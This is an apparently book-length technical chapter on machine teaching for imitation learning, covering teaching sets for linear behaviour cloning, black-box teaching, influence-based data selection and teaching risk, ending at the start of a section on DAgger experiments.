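For some learners, the best example is an incorrect one. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* describes ridge regression, a method that shrinks its estimates towards zero. Suppose the right response is to steer 2 degrees for each unit of displacement, and the shrinkage parameter is 0.1. One accurate example at a displacement of 1 produces an estimate of 2/1.1, or about 1.82. A teacher who knows about the shrinkage can show 2.2 degrees instead, which produces an estimate of exactly 2.

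Goldman and Kearns also constructed the hardest possible class to teach. Translated into policies, it contains one flawless policy and 1,000 others that each make a mistake in a different situation. Teaching the flawless policy takes a demonstration of all 1,000 situations, because each demonstration rules out only one faulty policy. So a correction in one state teaches the learner about other states only if the learner's hypotheses link them.

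### A demonstration as a set of inequalities

In *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2024) worked out the fewest demonstrations needed to teach a linear policy. Such a policy represents each action a in a state s as a list of numbers, the features φ(s, a). It scores the action by multiplying each feature by its weight in a list w and adding up the results, then takes the action with the highest score.

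Their main example is a game with diamonds. A board has six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond that differ in their number of edges. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges and, in a tie, the rightmost of the best ones. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 boards with at least one diamond. The learner uses two features, the slot number and the number of edges in that slot (0 if it is empty), so the score of a slot is

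$$w_1 \times \text{slot} + w_2 \times \text{edges}$$

The weights (1, 10), for example, follow the rule on every board.

To make the numbers concrete, let the four kinds be triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. Put a square in slot 1 and a triangle in slot 6, and leave the rest empty. The expert picks the square. A learner that agrees must give the square a strictly higher score than the triangle:

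$$w_1 + 4w_2 > 6w_1 + 3w_2, \quad\text{which means}\quad w_2 > 5w_1$$

The square must also beat each of the four empty slots, which adds four more inequalities. In general, a demonstration of action a in state s requires

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every other action } b$$

With |A| actions, each demonstration gives |A| − 1 inequalities. The expression in the large brackets is a *difference vector*. For the square against the triangle, it is (1 − 6, 4 − 3) = (−5, 1).

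Each inequality rules out half of all possible weights, and the weights that satisfy every inequality form the version space. This space is a cone with its tip at zero, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged, and the sum of two sets of weights that satisfy the inequalities also satisfies them. Bharti and colleagues count teaching as successful only if every set of weights in the cone picks the right action in every state, without ties. The demonstrations then work for any learner that chooses weights from the cone, so the teacher doesn't need to know which ones it will choose.

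### Why two boards are enough

We add a second board with triangles in slots 5 and 6. The expert picks slot 6, and the two triangles have the same number of edges, so the inequality reduces to w₁ > 0.

Together, w₁ > 0 and w₂ > 5w₁ ensure that the correct slot scores highest on all 15,624 boards. If another slot has fewer edges, the correct one gains at least w₂ over it from edges and loses at most 5w₁ from position, so it scores higher. If another slot has equally many edges, it must lie further left, and the correct one scores higher because w₁ is positive.

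A single board can't both establish w₂ > 5w₁ and show what the expert does in a tie, because the inequality comes only from boards where the expert picks slot 1, and the expert never picks slot 1 in a tie. The teaching dimension of the rule is therefore exactly two.

The general theorem relies on some inequalities following from others. Suppose the better diamond is two slots to the left of the other and has one more edge. The difference vector is (−2, 1), which equals (−5, 1) + 3 × (1, 0). Any weights that satisfy the inequalities for (−5, 1) and (1, 0) also satisfy this one, so the demonstration adds no information to the other two.

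The difference vectors from correct demonstrations in all states, added together in any positive amounts, form a second cone. Its *extreme rays* are the directions along its edges, which no combination of other directions in the cone can produce. In the diamond game, these are (−5, 1) and (1, 0). Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations teaches the policy if and only if its difference vectors include at least one on every extreme ray.

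Covering the rays is sufficient because every other difference vector is a sum of positive multiples of vectors on them, so every other inequality follows. It is also necessary, because if the teacher leaves out a ray, the vectors she has shown can't be combined in this way to produce it. A standard result about linear inequalities then shows that some weights satisfy every inequality she showed but violate the missing one. A learner with those weights could agree with every demonstration and still choose wrongly in the state the teacher left out.

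A learner taught this way matches the expert in every state, including those the expert would never visit. It makes no errors that could compound, so the length of the horizon doesn't matter.

### Finding the smallest set

Bharti and colleagues' algorithm, TIE (Teach using Iterative Elimination), has two stages. The first finds the extreme rays by testing the difference vectors one at a time. For a vector x, it solves the linear program

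$$\min_w\ w \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x' \ge 1 \ \text{ for every other remaining vector } x'$$

If the remaining vectors imply the inequality for x, the minimum of w · x is positive and the algorithm discards x. Otherwise, w · x has no lower bound and the algorithm keeps x. After one pass through the list, exactly one vector remains for each extreme ray.

The second stage searches for the fewest states that together cover all the rays, where a state covers the rays on which its difference vectors lie. This is the *set cover problem*, which Goldman and Kearns had shown to be equivalent to finding the smallest teaching set in a finite class. If the second stage solves the problem exactly, the number of states it chooses is the teaching dimension.

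The second stage is easy when there are two actions, because each demonstration gives one inequality and covers at most one ray. The whole problem is NP-hard with three or more actions. Bharti and colleagues prove this by turning any set cover problem into a teaching problem, with a state for each set and an extreme ray for each element. A method that always found the smallest teaching set quickly would also solve every set cover problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

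A greedy version of the algorithm repeatedly picks the state that covers the most uncovered rays. Bharti and colleagues state that its teaching set is at most log(|A| − 1) times the size of the smallest possible one. That can't be quite right as printed, because with three actions the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which would make the greedy set smaller than the smallest possible set. The usual guarantee for greedy set cover adds 1, giving 1 + log(|A| − 1), or about 2.6 for the six actions of the diamond game.

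The greedy algorithm's running time grows at worst with the cube of |S| × |A|, the number of states times the number of actions. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports much slower growth on the diamond game. The running time there grew almost in proportion to the number of boards, because the thousands of boards share a small number of difference vectors.

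### Diamonds, mazes and polygons

On the six-slot diamond game, the greedy algorithm found a teaching set of two boards. Bharti and colleagues found that it did much better than a teacher who shows every board and one who shows random boards until the set is sufficient. When the diamonds have three to six edges, about half of the 15,624 boards contain a tie for the best diamond, but only 353 give the inequality w₂ > 5w₁. A random teacher would therefore need about 44 boards on average to show one of those 353.

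These counts treat each state-action pair as one demonstration, as in Chernova and Veloso's highway game. A player removes the diamonds one after another, so one well-chosen game can provide both inequalities. If the board starts with a square in slot 1 and triangles in slots 5 and 6, the first pick gives w₂ > 5w₁ and the second gives w₁ > 0.

The second experiment used a platform that teaches children to program. The learner adds blocks of code to bring a turtle to a goal in a square maze. Each block turns the turtle left or right, moves it forward one cell, or uses a repeat instruction to move it forward k cells. A repeat block counts as two simple blocks, so the best program uses one only to replace three or more moves. The learner's features describe the direction and distance of the goal from the turtle after the existing code has run.

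A 5-by-5 maze has 2,400 combinations of turtle position, heading and goal, even before the learner has written any code. The greedy algorithm needed five demonstrations, one for each block, set in a maze where that block was the right choice. Bharti and colleagues then trained an SVM, a perceptron and a logistic regression model on the teaching sets, and all three learned the target policy.

Teaching sets are not always so small. In a third test, the *polygon tower*, each state is a number from 2 to n, and its difference vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon with that many sides. A hexagon's corners include those of a triangle, so demonstrating state 6 makes state 3 unnecessary. But the teacher still has to show every state that doesn't divide a larger one, which for n = 44 means 22 of the 43 states. The rule is as simple as possible, since the correct action is the same in every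 state. The size of a teaching set therefore depends on how the features connect the states, not on how easily a person can describe the rule.

### A worked correction

Bharti and colleagues start with a learner that has no data. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, applies their inequalities to a clone that already has some demonstrations, all of them correct.

Suppose the old data contain two boards. On one, there are squares in slots 5 and 6 and the expert picks slot 6, so w₁ > 0. On the other, there is a square in slot 3 and a triangle in slot 5, and the expert picks the square, so w₂ > 2w₁. The weights (1, 3) fit both choices, and training may well produce them.

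With a square in slot 1 and a triangle in slot 5, this clone scores the square at 1 + 12 = 13 and the triangle at 5 + 9 = 14, so it wrongly picks the triangle. It makes the same kind of mistake whenever the best diamond lies four or five slots to the left of a diamond with one fewer edge, which happens on 1,059 boards, about 7% of the total. On another 1,088 boards the distance is three slots and the scores are equal, so the clone could pick either diamond.

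A teacher who notices the fault can add one board. The table compares four choices for that board, each with a square on the left and a triangle on the right.

| Distance between the two diamonds | New inequality | Weights the clone may then have | Boards it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 slots | none | (1, 3) | 1,059, plus 1,088 ties |
| 3 slots | w₂ > 3w₁ | (1, 3.5) | 1,059 |
| 4 slots | w₂ > 4w₁ | (1, 4.5) | 353 |
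| 5 slots | w₂ > 5w₁ | any that fit | 0 |

Repeating the two-slot case adds nothing, and neither does using a pentagon and a square instead, because the difference vector is the same. The natural correction is to show the right choice in the four-slot case, where the clone failed. This repairs that board, but the clone may still fail in the rarer five-slot case and need another correction. One demonstration with the better diamond in slot 1 and the lesser in slot 6 repairs every board, including those on which nobody has yet seen a mistake.

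To choose that board, the teacher has to know that the clone weighs slot numbers against edges. Someone who knows only the rule of the game has no reason to think distance matters, since the rule uses position only to break ties.

The same reasoning works for any linear policy. Correct old demonstrations already cover some of the extreme rays, so the teacher can drop those rays from the set cover problem. The smallest set of states that covers the remaining rays is then the smallest set of corrections that guarantees the target policy. In the diamond game, the old demonstrations cover one of the two rays, so one correction is enough.

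### When old and new demonstrations conflict

If the old data contain a wrong action, adding the right one may leave no weights that fit all the data. Suppose somebody carelessly picked the triangle in slot 6 over the square in slot 1. This record requires w₂ < 5w₁, and the correction on the same board requires w₂ > 5w₁, so the version space is empty.

The two records can conflict even if they come from different boards. Picking a triangle in slot 6 over a square in slot 2 requires w₂ < 4w₁, which also rules out the correction. A person who checks the data for boards with two different answers would miss this conflict. A linear program can detect that no weights fit all the data, but the inequalities don't show which record is mistaken.

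The teacher can delete the bad record if she finds it. After that, one correct demonstration does its full work.

If the teacher can't delete a bad record, she has to outweigh it with corrections. Bharti and colleagues define their learners more generally as ones that minimise a loss over the dataset, and such a learner still gives an answer when nothing fits perfectly. If it minimises the number of records it gets wrong, and the data contain one bad record and one correction, then correct and incorrect weights each contradict one record, so the learner may settle on either. A second copy of the correction breaks the tie. If 40 old records contain this mistake, the teacher needs 41 corrections, but only one if she deletes the 40. Repetition can therefore be useful when the data contain mistakes, although it was useless in the worked example above.

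Training with the log loss gives a smoother version of the same result. After one bad record and k corrections, a policy flexible enough to fit this board separately would give the right action a probability of k/(k + 1), which is 0.9 with nine corrections. A policy that always takes its most probable action would then be right every time, but one that samples from its probabilities would still repeat the mistake one time in ten.

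Changing the rule after deployment causes the same trouble. If the owner decides that ties should go to the leftmost diamond, every old record of a tie becomes wrong, even though the expert made no mistake at the time. (How strongly to weight new data against old in practice is a matter for experiments.)

Repetition also helps a learner that makes its own mistakes. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) studies learners that sometimes misjudge whether a hypothesis agrees with an example. A "prudent" learner allows for the possibility of these errors, while a naive one ignores it. If the errors occur less than half the time and don't depend on the hypothesis, extra examples never lower the prudent learner's chance of ending up close to the target.

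### Learners that infer a reward

Some imitation learners use *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which they first infer the reward the expert seems to be pursuing and then plan their own actions to maximise it, rather than copying the expert's actions directly. Bharti and colleagues cite Cakmak and Lopes (2012) and Brown and Niekum (2019) on teaching such learners by demonstration.

The usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the expert chooses one route over another, the chosen route must have at least as high a total reward, which gives a linear inequality on the weights. For example, a delivery robot's expert might choose a dry 12-metre route over an 8-metre route with 3 metres of wet floor. If penalties add up, the extra penalty for 3 wet metres must be at least the penalty for travelling 4 metres. Each demonstration again removes half of the possible weights,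 but the vectors now contain feature totals over a whole future path, discounted if later steps count for less.

This can make a correction useful in more places. A cloned policy that learns a detour in one building may not take a similar one in another, but a learner that has inferred how strongly to avoid wet floor can plan a new route there. However, that learner needs a model of the building and has to do the planning. Bharti and colleagues regard cloning as the more natural choice when a helpful teacher is available, because it needs neither a model nor planning.

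Demonstrations in one environment may also leave the reward ambiguous. If a building has no wet floors, demonstrations there can't show how much the reward penalizes walking on them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects environments as well as feedback, again by set cover, so that the inferred reward still works when the environment's dynamics change. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) applies the same kind of inequalities with the roles reversed, so that the robot demonstrates and a person learns how it will behave.

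People seem to choose informative demonstrations to some extent without any algorithm. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which participants acted differently when teaching a task than when just performing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learned better from the teaching demonstrations.

### How far the results reach

The diamond game can be taught with few demonstrations because the learner has only two features. A learner with a separate entry for each board would have to see all 15,624, since a demonstration on one board would not affect any other. Some richer classes are also very hard to teach. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that the teaching dimension of fairly short logical formulas without negation can be exponentially large.

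A neural network lies somewhere between a learner with two features and a lookup table, and nobody can list its extreme rays, because its features change as it trains. *Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (2025) considers non-linear learners that adjust a whole function by gradient descent. It seeks a teaching sequence that minimises the distance between the learned function and the target, plus a penalty for every example, so the learner no longer has to match the target exactly. Iterative machine teaching, described in the review *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), adapts each example to the learner's current state, so it could in principle start from an already trained policy. There seems to be no direct extension of TIE to neural policies, or to learners whose existing data contain mistakes.

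The target policy must also be deterministic. If an expert is indifferent between two squares and picks the left one on one day and the right one on another in the same state, no weights satisfy both of the resulting strict inequalities. Some linear policy must also match the target in every state. With infinitely many states there may be infinitely many extreme rays, and then no finite set of demonstrations covers them all. Liu and Zhu found this obstacle for a threshold on the real line.

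Finally, the teacher must be able to show any state she likes. This is easy in a board game, but on a road the most informative state may be a near-collision at speed, which nobody can safely arrange. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may first have to steer the learner through the environment to reach a useful state. A person correcting a deployed robot usually has even less choice, because she sees only the states that come up while she is watching. If none of these states covers a missing ray, no number of corrections in them will guarantee the right policy.

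## What can be done when the teacher does not know how the learner learns

In the diamond game, the teacher knew that the clone scored each slot by its number and its edges, and so could choose one board that repaired every fault. Someone who corrects a neural policy seldom knows this much about how it learns. A *black-box learner* is one whose features, training algorithm or current parameters the teacher doesn't know. A demonstration that repairs one such learner may do nothing for another that makes the same mistakes.

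### Four things the teacher may not know

Suppose a car's state consists of p, its distance right of the lane's centre, and q, its heading, which is positive when the car points right. The correct rule is to steer left if p is above zero and right if p is below zero, whatever the heading. The teacher gives two examples, both with q = 0. She steers left at p = 0.5 and right at p = −0.5.

A linear SVM learns the correct rule from these examples, because its boundary lies midway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a teacher who can place two examples freely can always teach an SVM this way. But the rule "steer left if p + q is above zero" also fits both examples. A car that follows this rule steers right at p = 0.2 and q = −0.4, where it should steer left. So the same two examples can fail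 to teach the correct rule to a different training algorithm, even one that fits its data perfectly.

The learner's current parameters also matter. The perceptron, an early learning algorithm, changes its weights only when it gets an example wrong. If its weights for p and q both start at zero, the first example moves them to (0.5, 0), which gives the correct rule. If they start at (1, 1), the perceptron already gets both examples right, so it continues to follow p + q.

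Suppose the SVM has a third *feature*, the brightness of the camera image, which is −1 in shade and 1 in sun. If the teacher happened to record the left turn in sun and the right turn in shade, the SVM gives brightness twice the weight of position. It then steers right whenever the car is in shade and less than two metres right of centre. ALVINN's reliance on the ditch was the same kind of fault.

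The last unknown is how strongly the learner's earlier data or built-in assumptions favour one rule over another. Two learners might both follow p + q at present and use Bayes' theorem to compare it with the correct rule. Both assume that a demonstration is wrong one time in ten, but one favours the wrong rule by 2 to 1 and the other by 1,000 to 1. Each correction in a state where the rules disagree multiplies the odds for the correct rule by nine, so the first learner changes its behaviour after one correction and the second after four. Watching them drive beforehand would not show which was which. Old demonstrations that conflict with the corrections have a similar effect on a cloned policy.

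### Teaching every consistent learner at once

A cautious teacher can choose demonstrations that work for whichever learner in a family is hardest to teach. She might know only the features and that the learner will end up with a policy that agrees with all its data.

Whatever its algorithm, a consistent learner chooses a policy from the version space, the set of policies that agree with all the demonstrations. Neither its choice nor its starting parameters matter if every policy in that set acts correctly in every state. But some consistent learner could choose a faulty policy if even one remains. The learner that keeps the whole version space is therefore the hardest to teach, and any demonstrations that are enough to teach it are enough to teach every other consistent learner. TIE's teaching sets meet this standard, which is why three different algorithms could learn from the same maze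 demonstrations.

A teacher who does not know how the learner learns needs more demonstrations. For example, if a linear policy has two actions and 100 features, and the difference vectors span all 100 dimensions, then the cone of difference vectors has at least 100 extreme rays. Each demonstration covers at most one of them, so the teacher needs at least 100 demonstrations. If she knew that the learner was an SVM and could place her examples freely, she would need only two. With continuous states, the number she needs can be infinite, as it was for the threshold on the real line.

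The argument also doesn't cover learners that don't fit their data exactly. For instance, accurate examples chosen for consistent learners wouldn't correct the shrinkage in ridge regression. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover a network that stops training early or one whose old data contain mistakes.

If the teacher doesn't know the learner's features either, it may have to demonstrate every state. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with an example that we can reduce to a car with three sensors and six states. In three of the states, the sensors read (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the car should steer left. In the other three, the readings are the negatives of these, and the car should steer right. The learner puts a threshold on a single sensor, but the teacher doesn't know which one.

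For a learner that uses the first sensor, (1, 2, 3) and its negative are enough, because no other state has a first reading closer to zero. But if the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), every left turn she shows has a first reading of 2. The learner may then put its threshold at 1.5 and get the missing state wrong. The same happens with each of the other states, so she has to show all six. With 1,000 sensors she would have to show 2,000 states, although two would be enough if she knew which sensor the learner uses.

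If the learner could belong to any of k classes that each need t examples, a teacher who gets no feedback may need as many as tk examples. Dasgupta and colleagues find that when the states come from a continuous distribution, such a teacher can in general do no better than choosing examples at random.

### Testing the learner between demonstrations

A teacher who can test the learner can do much better. Dasgupta and colleagues give an algorithm for a learner with two possible actions that always agrees with the examples it has received. The teacher needs an upper bound N on the number of policies the learner can represent, but needn't know what they are. With m states, the procedure is:

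1. Give every state a weight of 1/m and draw a random threshold for it.
2. Train the learner on the examples so far, then test it in every state. Stop if it makes no mistakes.
3. Double the weights of the states it got wrong, and repeat until these weights add up to at least 1.
4. Whenever a state's weight passes its threshold for the first time, add that state and its correct action to the examples. Then return to step 2.

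States that the learner keeps getting wrong gain weight and eventually enter the teaching set. The method adapts an algorithm for a version of set cover in which the items to cover appear one at a time. Here the items are faulty policies, and the learner reveals one in each round.

If t examples would be enough for a teacher who knew everything, the expected number of examples is at most

$$\big(1 + t\log_2(2m)\big)\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

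The procedure stops within t log₂(2m) rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For t = 2, m = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, that gives about 500 examples and 28 rounds. Each round tests every state, so there are about 280,000 tests in total. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the teacher must test or demonstrate each state at least once, because the learner's only fault could be in a state she skipped.

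Testing a cloned policy on stored states takes little compute, but the teacher must know the correct action to mark each test. The expert therefore has to judge all 10,000 states, although only 500 become training examples. With a human expert, this removes most of the saving in effort. The method makes more sense when the labels already exist, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments. Their algorithm picked 19 of 4,000 labelled points in a synthetic dataset, and an SVM trained on those 19 came within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. The algorithm picked 4,445 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

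A second procedure avoids the unnecessary labels but requires the learner to report, for any state, whether the policies in its version space disagree about the action. The teacher goes through the states once in random order and demonstrates only where the policies disagree. The number of demonstrations now depends on how much the states affected by different faults overlap, which Dasgupta and colleagues measure with the disagreement coefficient. This coefficient is 2 for a threshold on a line, which gives a bound of about 430 demonstrations and 10,000 tests for the same m and N.

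To test whether policies in the version space disagree about a state, one can train the learner twice, once with each possible label, and check whether it fits the data both times. A large neural network can usually memorise either label, so the test would show disagreement almost everywhere and the teacher would have to label almost every state. In practice, the learner's confidence has to be used in place of the version space, as it was in Chernova and Veloso's highway game, but a network can have high confidence in a wrong label.

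Other methods assume different gaps in the teacher's knowledge. *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, 2018) lets the teacher estimate the learner's status by giving it "exams". Dasgupta and colleagues describe that paper's setting as one where the teacher and learner use different linear features but the teacher knows the training algorithm. *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022) chooses examples where the teacher and learner disagree most, and limits how far each update can move the learner.

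### A driving teacher who sets tests

Dasgupta and colleagues' teacher picks single states, but a driving instructor usually has to pick a road and then drive along it. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher like the driving instructor. The learner infers a reward and plans with it instead of cloning the teacher's policy.

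The learner's reward depends on a list of weights λ. After each demonstration ξ, it updates them by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \eta_t\left(\mu^{\pi_t} - \mu^{\xi}\right)$$

where η is a step size, μ^π is the discounted total of each feature that the learner's policy expects to collect from the same starting point, and μ^ξ is the total in the demonstration. (This is the form for rewards that are linear in the features.) If the learner would drive over more grass than the teacher did, for example, the weight on grass falls.

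An all-knowing teacher knows this rule, the current weights λ_t and target weights λ* that produce good driving. In each round she picks the demonstration that brings λ_{t+1} closest to λ*. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations she needs to bring the learner within ε of the expert's reward grows only with log(1/ε). This result requires that the learner's reward function can represent nearly expert behaviour, and that she always has a demonstration that moves the weights in nearly the right direction.

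The black-box teacher knows neither the learner's update rule nor its weights. Every B rounds, she has the learner drive k times from each starting state and records where it goes. Until the next tests, she uses these records to choose the starting state and demonstration for which the learner's estimated total reward differs most from the demonstration's. She needs to know the true reward to calculate this difference, but she doesn't need to know how the learner works.

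The experiment used a grid simulator with eight types of lane, five lanes of each type and 20 cells per lane, which gave 800 states. The expert's reward was −5 for hitting a car, −10 for a pedestrian, −1 for a stone, −0.5 for driving on grass and −1 for using a high-occupancy lane, with further penalties for having a car or pedestrian directly ahead. The learner had already practised on four lane types and could avoid cars and stones, but it still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and high-occupancy lanes.

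In results averaged over ten runs with B = 5 and k = 5, the black-box teacher's learner approached the target weights much faster than a learner given random demonstrations, and the all-knowing teacher's learner was faster still. On high-occupancy lanes, however, the black-box teacher closed the reward gap sooner than the all-knowing one because it targeted that gap directly. It mostly chose lanes with features the learner had not yet mastered, and usually stayed with one lane type for five rounds, until new tests changed its estimate.

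These gains are measured only in demonstrations and don't account for test drives. Running five tests from each of 40 starting states takes 200 test drives for every five demonstrations, which is reasonable in a simulator but probably not on a road.

In a second experiment, the strategy failed when the learner could not represent the reward. Kamalaruban and colleagues changed the reward so that a high-occupancy lane earned +1, but −5 if police were present. A reward that adds separate scores for the lane and the police can't express a penalty for the combination. A learner limited to such rewards made no progress on lanes with police. The reward gap stayed largest there, so the black-box teacher kept demonstrating those lanes, and its learner ended up worse overall than one taught by the random teacher. When the learner was given a reward function with squared terms, which can represent the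 combination, the black-box teacher was again much faster than the random teacher.

The log(1/ε) guarantee doesn't carry over to cloning, since it depends on the reward-learning update. The black-box selection rule could be used on a clone unchanged, because it needs only test drives and the true reward. However, a demonstration on one road may teach a clone less about other roads than it teaches a learner that infers a reward. The risk of getting stuck carries over more directly, because an engineer who always corrects the worst fault may spend all her demonstrations on one that the network can't learn to avoid. She could reduce that risk by switching to another fault when several corrections in a row leave the current one unchanged.

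### Estimating what each demonstration does

A robot's owner often has all the network's weights but can't tell how a demonstration will change the robot's behaviour. *Influence functions* estimate this without retraining. They calculate how the trained weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change a chosen quantity.

For a robot, the quantity of interest is success at the task, which depends on physics that nobody has written down as a formula. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, get round this by running the policy several times and giving each run τ a return R of 1 for success and −1 for failure. They prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, the influence of a demonstration ξ on the average return is

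$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here T is the number of steps, and ψ is how much giving the training pair (s, a) more weight would change the log-probability of the action a′ that the robot took in state s′. A demonstration therefore scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made those in failed runs more likely. Suppose its effects add up to 30 in a successful 100-step run and to 50 in a failed run of the same length. The two runs contribute 0.3 and −0.5, which average to −0.1, so the demonstration is classed as harmful.

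Unlike the teaching results above, this method was designed for cloned policies. Agia and colleagues used the scores to remove old demonstrations or to select from a batch of new ones, and then retrained the policy. They tested three tasks on a Franka robot arm, with only 25 runs to compute the scores and 25 to measure success:

- In a knot-tying task with 160 demonstrations of mixed quality, selecting data by influence improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over removal and selection.
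- In a task where the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf, 80 demonstrations slid the box and 40 picked it up and moved it. After the experimenters changed how the box's weight was distributed, the original policy still slid it and failed every time. The retrained policies picked it up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.
- In a task of pulling a book off a shelf, the original policy had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, even when another book lay on top. Retraining raised success from 44% to 84%, or from 11 runs in 25 to 21.

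The box task is a useful test because the original policy had no successful runs to learn from. The method traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. Another method, which scored demonstrations by consistency, gave higher scores to the smoother sliding motion, and its policy kept failing.

These results are good evidence that the scores can separate helpful groups of demonstrations from harmful ones, but weaker evidence about single demonstrations. Agia and colleagues mainly judged the scores by how well policies performed after selection. A direct check would remove one demonstration, retrain, and compare the change in success with the prediction. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Agia and colleagues also say that ranking needs less accuracy than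 predicting the size of an effect.

The calculation also involves several approximations. The robots used diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The obvious way to compute ψ worked poorly, as the training examples with the highest computed influence rarely resembled the situation in question. The researchers instead used a substitute that earlier work on image generators had found to predict the effects of removing data better. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

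The method also scores each demonstration separately, so it misses interactions between them. Suppose two boards in the diamond game give the same necessary inequality. Removing either board changes nothing, because the other remains, but removing both lets the fault return. Scores for single demonstrations can't show this, and the same problem could lead a teacher to add ten corrections that all have the same effect.

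The benefit of selection also varies with the task. On a simulated lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. When the task was to fit a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

The main limitation for someone planning corrections is that CUPID can score a demonstration only after its actions have been recorded. It can help her choose which of 50 new recordings to add, but it can't rank situations that nobody has demonstrated. CUPID is also part of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

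Even when the learner really is closed, a smaller model may help select its training data. Agia and colleagues selected data using a small policy trained for one task, then fine-tuned π₀, a much larger general-purpose robot model, on the selected data. π₀ improved on both tasks they tried. They suggest this worked because the removed demonstrations were clumsy or unreliable in themselves, so almost any learner would have done better without them. The method may not work for a fault that comes from the large model's own features.

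### When teacher and learner perceive different things

Testing and influence estimates can't help if the learner has no access to what the expert responds to. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyses this problem for a learner that tries to match the expert's feature totals, which is again a reward-based learner rather than a clone.

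Their smallest example has five cells in a row with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. But the learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell. A policy that goes to the left-hand end visits the middle cell equally often, so the learner may choose that policy and earn −0.75 per step. More demonstrations of the best policy wouldn't help, because both policies match them perfectly on that feature.

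A worse demonstration is safer here. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns only 0.25 per step. The learner may again copy the mirror image, but it would then lose only 0.25 per step.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the *teaching risk*. Let the true reward be w*·φ(s), where w* is a list of weights of length 1, and let the learner observe Aφ(s) instead of the features φ(s). The matrix A might, for instance, keep some features and drop the rest. The teaching risk is

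$$\rho = \max_{\|v\|\le 1,\ Av = 0}\ w^* \cdot v$$

The vectors v with Av = 0 are changes in the features that the learner can't detect, so ρ is the most reward that an undetectable change of length 1 can carry. If the learner matches the expert's feature totals to within η, as far as it can observe them, its true reward differs from the expert's by less than

$$\frac{\eta}{\sigma} + \rho D$$

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies and σ measures how much A shrinks the differences the learner can detect. More demonstrations can reduce η, but they have no effect on ρD.

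In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, its highest possible value, because the one cell the learner can recognise has no reward. A sensor that recognises the right-hand end would lower ρ to about 0.77, and another for the left-hand end would lower it to about 0.45. Haug and colleagues' algorithm always adds the feature that reduces ρ most. It requires information about what the learner can observe, but not about how it learns. Over 100 random grid worlds, it did clearly better than adding features at random, and almost as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner with every candidate feature. The bound is pessimistic, as many learners with a high teaching risk still performed well.

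The formula for ρ doesn't apply to a cloned policy, which gives a different result in the five-cell example. A clone copies actions, so it learns to go right from the middle cell and can't end up with the mirror image. It can't tell the other cells apart, and long demonstrations contain about as many moves left as right there. If it samples its actions in those proportions, it spends its time among the three cells on the right and earns about 0.5 per step. That is much better than −0.75, but further demonstrations of the best policy won't raise it to 0.75.

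Hidden features can do more harm than that to a clone. Suppose a car's camera can't see pedestrians at a certain crossing, and the human driver brakes for them on 30 of 100 passes. A flexible clone trained with the log loss will brake 30% of the time, whether or not anyone is there. Its owner then adds 40 corrections, all with a pedestrian present. The data now contain 70 stops in 140 passes, so the clone brakes half the time. It misses 50% of pedestrians instead of 70%, but it also stops at 50% of empty crossings instead of 30%. Further corrections can only reduce one error by increasing the other, so the car needs a sensor that can detect pedestrians.

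## Simulation experiments with programmed experts

In a simulator, a program can replace the human demonstrator. The program can easily label any state a policy reaches, and researchers can repeat a task thousands of times from identical starting conditions. They can therefore count how many labels a method needs without a tired or careless teacher affecting the count.

Copying a program that can already do the task is useful when the program relies on information the learner won't have, which is often the case. For example, the program may read exact positions from a game's memory, while the learner receives only the screen image. In other experiments, the expert is a trained neural network, and researchers copy it only to test the method.

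### DAgger in two video games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games in 2011. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the expert was still a person. The track floats in space, and when a kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle. The kart's speed was fixed. The policy chose a steering angle five times a second, as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each training round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

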